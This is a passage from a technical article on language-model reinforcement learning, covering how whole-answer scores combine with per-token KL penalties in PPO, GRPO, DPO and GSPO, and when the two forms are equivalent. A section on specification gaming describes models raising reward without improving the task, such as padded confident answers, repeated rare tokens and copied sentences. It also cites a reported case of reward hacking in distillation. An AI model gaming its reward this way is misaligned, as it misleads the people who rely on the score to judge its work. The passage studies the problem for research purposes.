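# Whole-answer rewards and per-token penalties in language model reinforcement learning

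## How a score for a whole answer is combined with penalties on single tokens

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a program scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use this method late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, it often comes from a checker that compares the result with a known solution or runs tests on the code.

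An answer usually gets one score, however long it is. But a language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and much of the arithmetic that turns the score into an update works token by token. A thousand-token answer can have one score, a thousand small penalties and a thousand running estimates of how well it is going. Researchers disagree about whether this mismatch matters. Some think the two units describe the same problem, some want the update to use the same unit as the reward, and others think the problem lies in what the reward measures, whatever its unit.

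### Text as a series of token choices

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until the draw produces a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

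$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *y*ₜ its *t*-th token and *T* its length. The policy π is the language model being trained; in reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Because of this sum, anything that depends on the log-probability of an answer splits exactly into one piece per token.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) models text generation as a token-level Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The only randomness is in the policy's choice of token, since the new state is always the old one with that token added to the end. The EOS token ends the episode, and no reward comes after it. A coarser model treats the prompt as the only state and the entire answer as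 a single action. Theorists call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where each pull gives one payout.

Standard RLHF defines the reward as in a bandit problem, where the whole answer is a single action, but optimizes the model token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call this an "interesting contradiction". *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the two descriptions share one objective, so mixing them need not be an error.

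### From a preference to a reward for each token

The grade in RLHF begins with comparisons. For InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI later reused for ChatGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. A reward model then learned to give each answer a score *r*(*x*, *y*) such that differences in score predict the labelers' choices:

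$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and a gap of 1 into about 73%. Only the gap between scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. The reward model takes in the prompt and the finished answer and returns one number, without scoring individual tokens.

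Such a model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that chased the score alone could soon leave that region. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the charge for the answer as a whole:

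$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio is positive when the policy gives the answer more probability than the reference policy does. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference policy's. The coefficient β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. Ziegler and colleagues used this KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model was valid and to preserve some variety in the output. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

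Since the log-probability is a sum over tokens, so is the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, gives the reward for each token that results:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} & t < T \\[2ex] -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + r(x,y) & t = T \end{cases}$$

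Every token gets its own KL term, and the last token also gets the reward model's score for the whole answer. If an answer is cut off by the length limit, the implementation in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* replaces this score with a large negative reward, such as −10. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that such rules are used because the reward model has not learned to judge truncated text and scores it unpredictably.

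The return from a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. Reinforcement learning in other fields usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ below 1. RLHF almost always sets γ to 1 because, as Lambert argues, the score is for the complete answer and there is no reason to give early tokens a smaller share of it.

Suppose a four-token answer has a score of 1.0 and β = 0.1. We get the returns by adding up the rewards backwards from the last token.

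| Token | Log-ratio | KL term | Score | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.010 | | −0.010 | 0.960 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.005 | | +0.005 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.030 | | −0.030 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 0.05 | −0.005 | 1.0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The log-ratios add up to 0.4, so the whole-answer formula gives 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, which is also the return from the first token. The four returns lie within 0.035 of each other because the score adds 1.0 to each of them, whether or not that token helped the answer. The second token's KL term is above zero, so it acts as a small reward instead of a penalty. This happens because the log-ratio of a single sampled token can be negative, even though a KL divergence cannot.

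Answers in real training are much longer, and the total penalty can grow with length because each token adds a KL term, while the whole answer still gets only one score. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used β = 0.05 for most runs and allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. At those settings, an answer of 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of only 0.02 would incur a total penalty of 1.0, as much as the entire score in the example.

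Whether a return of 0.96 is good depends on what the policy usually gets from that prompt, so algorithms subtract an expected return. The value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a partial answer, and the advantage is the return minus that estimate. If the critic predicts 0.90 before each of the four tokens, the advantages are 0.06, 0.07, 0.065 and 0.095, and the update makes all four tokens more likely. With the same answer and score but a prediction of 0.98, the advantages are −0.02, −0.01, −0.015 and 0.015, and the update makes the first three tokens less likely. Most implementations replace the plain return with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes observed rewards with the critic's later predictions in a proportion controlled by a parameter λ.

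### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Ziegler and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both used the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a batch of answers, the formula above gives each token a reward, the critic gives each token a value, and the difference is the token's advantage *A*ₜ. After one update, the policy no longer matches the version that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with an importance ratio ρₜ, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. It maximizes the smaller of ρₜ*A*ₜ and clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ₜ, where clip keeps ρₜ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, as in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. PPO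 trains the critic alongside the policy, and because the critic is typically a network of the same size, PPO needs a lot of memory.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that drops the critic and needs less memory. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct and score 1 and the other two score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss rather than part of the reward, and Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning models now leave it out. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024)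 gives the objective with one importance ratio for the whole answer, while Lambert expands it into a ratio for each token and classes GRPO as a token-level method in this respect.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known result that the policy that maximizes score minus KL penalty is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward *r* gives β times the log-ratio of policy to reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the preference formula for reward models becomes a loss on the policy itself, −log σ(β × log-ratio of the preferred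 answer − β × log-ratio of the rejected answer). The implicit reward of an answer is β times its log-ratio, summed over its tokens. Training uses a fixed set of answer pairs and raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

The three methods thus differ in what they apply to the whole answer and what to each token. The table shows the usual form of each method. Implementations vary most in the last row, where the averaging rule affects how much long answers count.

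| Quantity | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Per answer, added at the last token | Per answer | Per answer: implicit, a sum over tokens |
| KL penalty | Per token, inside the reward | Per token, a separate term in the loss | No separate term; the reference policy enters through each answer's log-ratio |
| Baseline or value | Per token, from the critic | One for the group of answers to a prompt | None; the other answer in the pair serves as comparison |
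| Advantage | Per token | Per answer, copied to all its tokens | None; one weight per pair |
| Importance ratio | Per token | Per token in most code, per answer in some formulas | None |
| Loss average | Over tokens | Within each answer, then over answers | Over pairs |

### Specification gaming, noise and collapse

A score stands in for something its designers cannot measure directly, such as helpfulness. Specification gaming is behaviour that raises the trained score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or even while harming it. Lambert discusses it under over-optimization and gives examples such as long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than short ones, or rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. The sign of it is that the optimized score rises while an independent measure of the task falls.

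The optimized score is whatever quantity the updates push up. Under PPO, it includes the KL penalty, so it can rise because the reward model's score rises or because the penalty shrinks. A policy that found an easy way to shrink the penalty would be gaming the objective even if its reward-model score stayed flat.

It is harder to make an evaluation independent of the training reward. Lambert reproduces an experiment in which researchers split preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. A second reward model of this kind exposes errors specific to the first, but it misses any mistake that the labelers made in both halves. Ziegler and colleagues ran into that problem when they trained models to write summaries. The models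 mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred the results even to reference summaries by human writers. The researchers suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose judgments trained it, since high marks are then evidence only that the model fits those judgments.

Overfitting can look similar to gaming a reward model, but an overfitted policy scores worse on new prompts than on training prompts by the same measure. A policy that games its reward model can score well on new prompts too.

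Noisy gradients are a separate problem, which arises because each update is estimated from a limited sample of answers. The estimate is especially noisy when most rewards are 0 and a few are 1. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token whose probability is being updated. Noise makes learning slow and uneven, but over many batches it does not favour one particular wrong behaviour, so the score and the independent measure improve or stall together.

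Training can also break down because of stale estimates. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes an attempt to save time by sampling answers to 512 prompts at once instead of 64, while still updating on 64 at a time. By the later updates, the stored probabilities and values came from an outdated model, and training became severely unstable. The critic had not learned fast enough to supply reliable advantages. Recomputing the probabilities and values with the current model before each update solved the problem. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, while average benchmark performance fell only from 61.7% to 61.1%. The fix left the reward unchanged, so the instability did not come from a behaviour that the reward scored too highly. A collapse is evidence of gaming only if the optimized score was rising while task performance fell; if both fell together, the optimization failed.

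## The view that whole-answer and per-token objectives are equivalent

In the four-token example, the whole-answer formula and the return from the first token both came to 0.96. Some researchers think this agreement holds in general. In their view, giving the complete answer one score and one penalty is the same objective as giving its tokens a series of rewards with the same total. Brown and colleagues state this explicitly for training without a discount factor. *Back to Basics* (2024), which compares PPO with simpler algorithms, argues under the heading "Modeling Partial Completions is Not Necessary" that choosing a thousand tokens in turn amounts to choosing one thousand-token answer, because the policy's choices are the only source of randomness.

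If the two objectives give every policy the same score, the same policy is best under both. Switching between whole answers and tokens then neither adds nor removes ways to game the score. The argument for equivalence uses a rule about KL divergences, a theorem about extra rewards, and a second derivation of DPO.

### The chain rule for the KL penalty

The reward model's score needs no proof, because it enters the sum only once. For the penalty, Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, start from the fact that an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Averaging over answers that the policy writes gives

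$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

Each term depends only on token *t* and the text before it, so later tokens drop out of its average. For a given text so far, the average log-ratio of the next token is by definition the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Putting that divergence in place of each term gives the chain rule:

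$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

In this example, the KL divergence between whole-answer distributions equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences. The language has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and every answer is two tokens long. The reference policy always gives each token a probability of 0.5. The policy being trained starts with *a* 80% of the time. After *a* it chooses evenly, and after *b* it chooses *a* 90% of the time. It therefore gives the answers *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.18 and 0.02, while the reference policy gives each 0.25. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy over whole answers is 0.266. The per-token divergence is 0.193 for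 the first token, 0 for the second token after *a*, and 0.368 for the second token after *b*. The trained policy starts with *b* 20% of the time, so the expected sum is 0.193 + 0.2 × 0.368 = 0.266.

The EOS token counts as a choice like any other. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states that the sum of token divergences equals the divergence between answers only if both use the same distribution over complete, terminated sequences. The paper also uses the chain rule to divide the penalty exactly over units larger than a token. It groups answers by the action they stand for, such as all the wordings of one command, and splits the divergence into a part between actions and a part between wordings of the same action. If the reward depends only on the action, the best policy changes how often it chooses each action but keeps the reference policy's mix of wordings for each action.

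Two objectives that are equal for every policy have the same gradient, but the formulas for estimating it can look different. A whole-answer method multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by the same total, whereas a token-level method uses each token's own return, which excludes the penalties on earlier tokens because a later token cannot affect them. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the terms from earlier penalties average to zero, so leaving them out makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that weighting whole answers by their reward gives a gradient of the classical per-token form, with the answer's reward minus a baseline for the prompt in place of the token's advantage.

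### Rewards that telescope

The chain rule covers a penalty that is already a sum, but developers may also want to add rewards during an answer, for instance when a solution reaches a promising intermediate result. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when such additions leave the best policy unchanged. The paper uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding Φ(next state) − Φ(state) to the agent's reward at each step does not change the best policy. With a discount factor γ, the addition is γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).

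In text generation without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel when the additions are summed over an answer, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is 0 at the end of every answer, each answer to a prompt loses the same amount, Φ(prompt), so the ranking of answers is unchanged. In the general proof, the value of every action in a state falls by Φ(state), so the best action remains the best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that values shift by this amount under every policy. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal as well.

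A natural choice for Φ is the value function. Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps. Its chance of a correct final answer is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after step 1 and 0.4 after step 2. The final answer is correct, so the reward is 1.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Reward | Reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 (answer finished) | 1 | 0.6 |

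The increments add up to 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5. For a wrong answer to the same problem, they would add up to −0.5, whatever steps it took. The gap between a correct and a wrong answer is therefore still 1. The increments lower the total for every answer to the problem by the same 0.5, and they give the developer a signal at every step, including a negative one for the step that made success less likely.

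Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any addition that lacks this form may change the best policy. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle travelling to a goal. Every move has a penalty of 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction but no extra penalty for moving back. A move forward and a move back then give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle gets more reward by repeating this loop forever than by collecting the 100 points at the goal. With potentials, the move back would subtract an extra 3, and the loop would total −2. The example is based on a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

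The theorem is simpler to apply to language models because every token lengthens the text, so a model cannot return to an earlier state. Any set of token bonuses can therefore be written as differences of a potential Φ, where Φ of a partial answer is the sum of the bonuses so far. Only the totals for finished answers then need checking. Bonuses are harmless if they add up to the same amount for every finished answer to a prompt. Otherwise they can make a worse answer score higher than a better one, for example when a longer answer collects more bonuses, just as an agent can by riding in circles.

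### The token-level derivation of DPO

DPO looks like the purest whole-answer method, since its loss compares two complete answers. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss from single tokens. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest expected total of rewards minus KL penalties that any policy can obtain from the partial answer *s*. At each token, the problem has the form for which DPO already has a solution, with the token's own reward plus the value of the next state in the role of the score. The best policy therefore satisfies

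$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *s*′ is the text after adding token *a*, and *V*\*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is potential-based shaping with *V*\* as the potential. Summed over the answer, the values cancel as before:

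$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r(x,y) - V^*(x)$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the sum of the token rewards. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as in the whole-answer derivation and leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

The two-token language shows how a reward at the end affects earlier tokens. Let β = 1, and suppose that *aa* has a reward of 1 and the other three answers have a reward of 0. Working backwards gives a *V*\* of 0.620 after *a*, 0 after *b* and 0.357 at the prompt. The log-ratio of the first *a* is 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263, even though no reward has arrived yet, and that of the second *a* is 1 − 0.620 = 0.380. They sum to 0.643, which is 1 − 0.357. The best policy begins with *a* 65% of the time and follows it with another *a* 73% of the time, so it writes *aa* with probability 0.475, the same probability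 that the whole-answer formula gives.

A policy that adjusted each token by that token's own reward would instead leave the first choice at 50%, because no reward arrives there, and write *aa* with probability 0.366. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for distillation, where a student model learns to imitate one or more teachers. When the student minimizes its average divergence from several teachers over whole answers, the best probability for a token combines the teachers' probabilities for it with a factor for everything that could follow.

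That factor can have odd effects. In one of their examples, an expert teacher with a weight of 0.9 picks the right first token 99% of the time. After the right first token, it gives one option a 99% probability at each later step, but after the wrong one it chooses evenly. The other teacher always chooses evenly. The combined policy picks the right first token 98% of the time for one-token answers and about 85% of the time for 40-token answers. From 68 tokens on, the wrong first token is more likely, because its many middling continuations together outweigh the few excellent ones that follow the right token. The whole-answer objective and its exact token-level version both have this policy as their optimum, so their equivalence does not guarantee that the optimum is sensible.

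A method can also work on tokens without being equivalent to DPO. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) judge each token by the reward that would follow if the reference policy, rather than the best policy, generated the rest of the answer. Their preference formula contains the DPO comparison plus an extra term, the difference between the two answers' accumulated divergence from the reference policy.

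### What the equivalence says about single tokens

Rafailov and colleagues derive that a DPO-trained model contains an implicit estimate of each token's contribution, although nobody labelled individual tokens. They looked for these estimates in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts. For a post about an entry-level job offer at $38,000, they changed a correct summary to mention $250,000 and a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The false tokens stood out, while the others kept roughly the values they had in the correct summary. The paper shows three examples with planted errors and describes the evidence as qualitative.

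A search experiment tested whether the log-ratios measure progress. If they do, keeping the most probable partial answers during generation should also find answers with a higher reward. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, with GPT-4 as the judge on 256 test prompts. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers read as over-optimization. These results are hard to interpret because the experiment covered only DPO-trained models. This kind of search can help other language models too, so the gain may owe little to what DPO learned about individual tokens.

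The mathematical equivalence does not guarantee that training on ordinary preference data will assign credit to the right tokens. For a given pair of answers, the DPO loss depends only on each answer's total implicit reward, so a model could move 0.2 of implicit reward from an answer's second token to its ninth without changing the loss on that pair. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) makes the related objection that labels on complete answers leave preferences over partial answers unmodelled, which makes the theoretical optimum hard to reach in practice.

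Preferences over every possible answer would determine how each answer's total is split among its tokens, because a token that many answers share has to fit all their totals at once. In the two-token language, the rewards of all four answers together determine the 0.263 for the first *a*. Real datasets have only a few answers per prompt, so the split depends on how the network generalizes from other prompts. Even with complete data, one could not tell from the log-ratios which words the labelers had liked or disliked. If an earlier token guarantees a reward given at the last token, moving the reward to that earlier token changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, because the move is a form of potential-based shaping.

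### Conditions for the equivalence

The derivations rely on assumptions that training code often breaks. The whole-answer and per-token forms match under these conditions:

1. The objective adds up token terms and does not average them. In the three-step example, dividing by the number of steps would turn the total of 0.5 into 0.17. A correct six-step answer from the same starting value would also total 0.5 but average 0.08, so the two answers would no longer be equally good.

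2. There is no discounting. With γ = 0.99, a score of 1 at the end of a 1,000-token answer is worth about 0.00004 at the first token, and a short answer beats a long one with the same score.

3. The gradient counts a token's effect on later penalties. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets the two versions side by side: the whole-answer gradient weights a token by the sum of its own and all later log-ratios, while the gradient of separate token penalties uses only the token's own. In the first two-token example, starting with *b* leads to a later divergence of 0.368 and starting with *a* leads to none. If the second choice stays as it is, the full gradient of the penalty settles on *a* 59% of the time, which minimizes the total. The truncated gradient settles on 50%. Zucchet and Linderman compare the truncation to setting γ to 0, and Tang and Munos found it in widely used training code.

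4. The answers come from the policy itself. The chain rule averages over texts that the policy writes. If the reference policy wrote the first token in the two-token example, the sum would be 0.377 instead of 0.266. The rewards raise a similar problem once the policy has moved away from the version that produced the samples. The exact correction for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' importance ratios, whereas token-level methods apply each token's ratio separately. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) justifies this as a first-order approximation, which replaces the product with 1 plus the sum of the small deviations. If every ratio is 1.001, the product over 100 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation 1.100. Over 1,000 tokens they are 2.72 and 2.00. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the resulting gap between the gradients by a quantity that is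 zero when all ratios are 1 and can grow exponentially with the sum of their absolute logarithms.

5. The value estimates are accurate, or λ is 1. With λ = 0, the three steps in the table get advantages of 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. With λ = 1, each gets the final reward minus the value before it, which makes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. Averaged over many answers, both give the same update if the values are right. If the critic had put the value after step 2 at 0.9 instead of 0.4, λ = 0 would credit that step with +0.2 and encourage a mistake. The increments would still add up to 0.5, so the total would not expose the error. With λ = 1, the estimates serve only as baselines, and errors in them add noise without bias.

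6. Any finer rewards telescope. They must add up to the same amount for every finished answer to a prompt, apart from the answer's own score. Rewards for individual reasoning steps often fail this test.

Two of these conditions become harder to meet as answers get longer. Small departures from the sampling policy accumulate, both in the importance ratios and in the difference between the texts that the two policies produce. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the divergence between the two distributions of text before token *t* is at most *t* − 1 times the largest divergence at any single token. With the same code and settings, the equivalence may therefore be a good approximation for a short summary but a poor one for a long chain of reasoning.

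### Equal optimum, unequal learning

Even when all six conditions hold, the theorems compare only finished policies and average updates, not the number of samples training needs. Ng and colleagues recommended potentials because good ones can substantially shorten learning without changing the best policy. Klassen describes the ideal case, in which Φ is the optimal value function. The best obtainable future reward is then 0 from every state, and the next reward alone shows whether the agent has made a mistake.

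Language model training is often far from that ideal. If an algorithm subtracts only the starting value of 0.5 from the final reward, all three steps in the table get an advantage of 0.5, including the one that cut the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4. Over many samples, the bad step does become less likely, because answers that contain it succeed less often than answers that take another route from the same point. But 40% of the answers that contain it succeed, and each of those makes it more likely. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) traces unstable training to this effect. With one reward at the end and an imperfect value function, the advantages of an answer's tokens are highly correlated and often share a sign, so they are a poor guide to which choices mattered.

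The mathematically correct gradient can be less practical than a truncated one. Zucchet and Linderman note that the part that accounts for later penalties is noisy and takes a lot of computation to estimate, so dropping it may be necessary in practice. The same part makes a model respond to how its choices change the texts on which it is later scored. Zucchet and Linderman consider this consistent with the reward hacking that Gu and colleagues reported in 2024 after training a student model on the whole-answer divergence alone. Dropping this part biases the update but weakens the incentive to steer towards texts where low penalties are easy to get.

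## The view that reward and update should use the same unit

Whole-answer and per-token training match exactly only while the policy that writes the answers is also the one being updated. Developers break this condition to save time. Even when it holds, a model learns slowly which tokens helped if it gets only one score at the end. Some researchers conclude that the reward and the update should use the same unit, but they disagree about which to change. One group keeps the single score and updates the model on whole answers, while the other keeps the token-level update and splits the score into a reward for each token.

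### Importance ratios for tokens and answers

When developers make several updates on one large batch of answers, the later updates use samples from an older policy. The policy can differ from the one that generated the answers even before the first update, because separate programs generate the answers and compute the gradients, with different rounding errors.

Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch. If policy μ wrote the answers, the expected reward of policy π is

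$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,R(x,y)\right]$$

The fraction is the sequence-level importance ratio, which is the product of the token-level ratios ρₜ. Over a long answer, it tends to become very large or very close to zero. Suppose that the tokens' log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that a typical token is about 5% more or less likely than when μ chose it. The ratio for the whole answer still averages 1, but its median is 0.29 for answers of 1,000 tokens and 0.000004 for answers of 10,000. At 10,000 tokens, half of the average comes from answers with ratios above about 270,000, and only about three answers in ten million have a ratio that high. A batch of a thousand answers will almost never include one, so nearly every answer in it has a weight close to zero.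 *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* describes the exact whole-answer gradient as unusable in most cases for this reason.

### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, blame GRPO's token-level ratios for the collapse of training runs on large models. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings did not fix a collapsed run. They argue that an importance ratio corrects a mismatch only on average over many draws from the same distribution, but training uses a single draw at each position in an answer, so the ratios add noise that builds up over long answers. They conclude that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward".

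The correction can still work with a single draw per position, because the noise can cancel over the thousands of positions in a batch. However, token-level ratios leave out the change in which texts the policy reaches before it chooses the token. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that an exact correction has to include this factor.

The method of Zheng and colleagues, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), uses one ratio per answer and takes its *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens:

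$$s = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \rho_t\right)$$

It then maximizes the smaller of *sA* and clip(*s*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*, where *A* is the group-relative advantage from GRPO. All tokens in an answer have the same weight in the update, and clipping removes the whole answer.

The root keeps *s* close to 1 at any length, so the clipping range has to be very narrow. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for their GRPO runs. A narrow range for *s* can still allow a large change in the answer's probability. At *s* = 1.0004, an answer of 1,000 tokens is 1.5 times as likely as it was when the policy wrote it, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is 55 times as likely.

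On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GSPO reached higher training accuracy than GRPO with the same amount of computation, and scored better on mathematics and programming benchmarks. It did so even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of the tokens, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. The model is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses only a few of its subnetworks, or experts, for each token. After one update, about 10% of the experts used for the same text had changed, which made the token-level ratios jump. GRPO needed a workaround, Routing Replay, which stores the original choice of experts and reuses it during the update. GSPO trained stably without it because, according to Zheng and colleagues, the probability of a whole answer changes little even when the probabilities of single tokens jump.

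Whether GSPO works because its units match is less clear. Because of the root, *s* no longer corrects for the mismatch. In the bell-curve example, the median answer of 10,000 tokens has an exact ratio of 0.000004, but its *s* is 0.9988. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested the weight's effect by removing it and keeping only the clipping of whole answers. On mathematics problems, again with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 MoE model, the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. GSPO's advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out the clipped answers.

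*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* points out that averaging over an answer can also hide large local changes. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, a token that has become half as likely lowers *s* by only 0.00007, well inside GSPO's range. PPO would have stopped pushing that token down once its ratio reached 0.8. Conversely, once *s* leaves the range, all the answer's tokens drop out of the update, including those whose probabilities have hardly moved. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that GSPO often needs cautious clipping, which slows learning, and that a shared ratio obscures which tokens deserve credit. The second complaint is weaker, because all tokens share one advantage in GRPO too, and a token's ratio shows only how far its probability has moved, not whether the token helped.

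*SPPO* (2026) makes a similar change to PPO. It treats the whole answer as one action and uses a single value estimate as the baseline. On mathematics benchmarks it did significantly better than standard PPO and matched group-based methods, which have to sample several answers to each prompt.

### Trust regions and answer length

Clipping is a rough way to enforce a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the sampling policy for old samples to predict the effect of an update. The prediction comes from a surrogate objective, which sums the token-level ratios, weighted by the answer's advantage. Theorists have long known a bound on how far the surrogate can be from the true change in expected reward.

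The bound combines two effects at each token. The first is the change in the policy's choice of token, which the bound limits through ε, the largest total variation distance between the two next-token distributions. Total variation is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The second effect is the change in the text before the token, which is at most (*t* − 1)ε. Multiplying the two and adding up over *T* tokens gives

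$$|\text{error}| \le 4\varepsilon^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1) = 2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2 \le T(T-1)\,\delta$$

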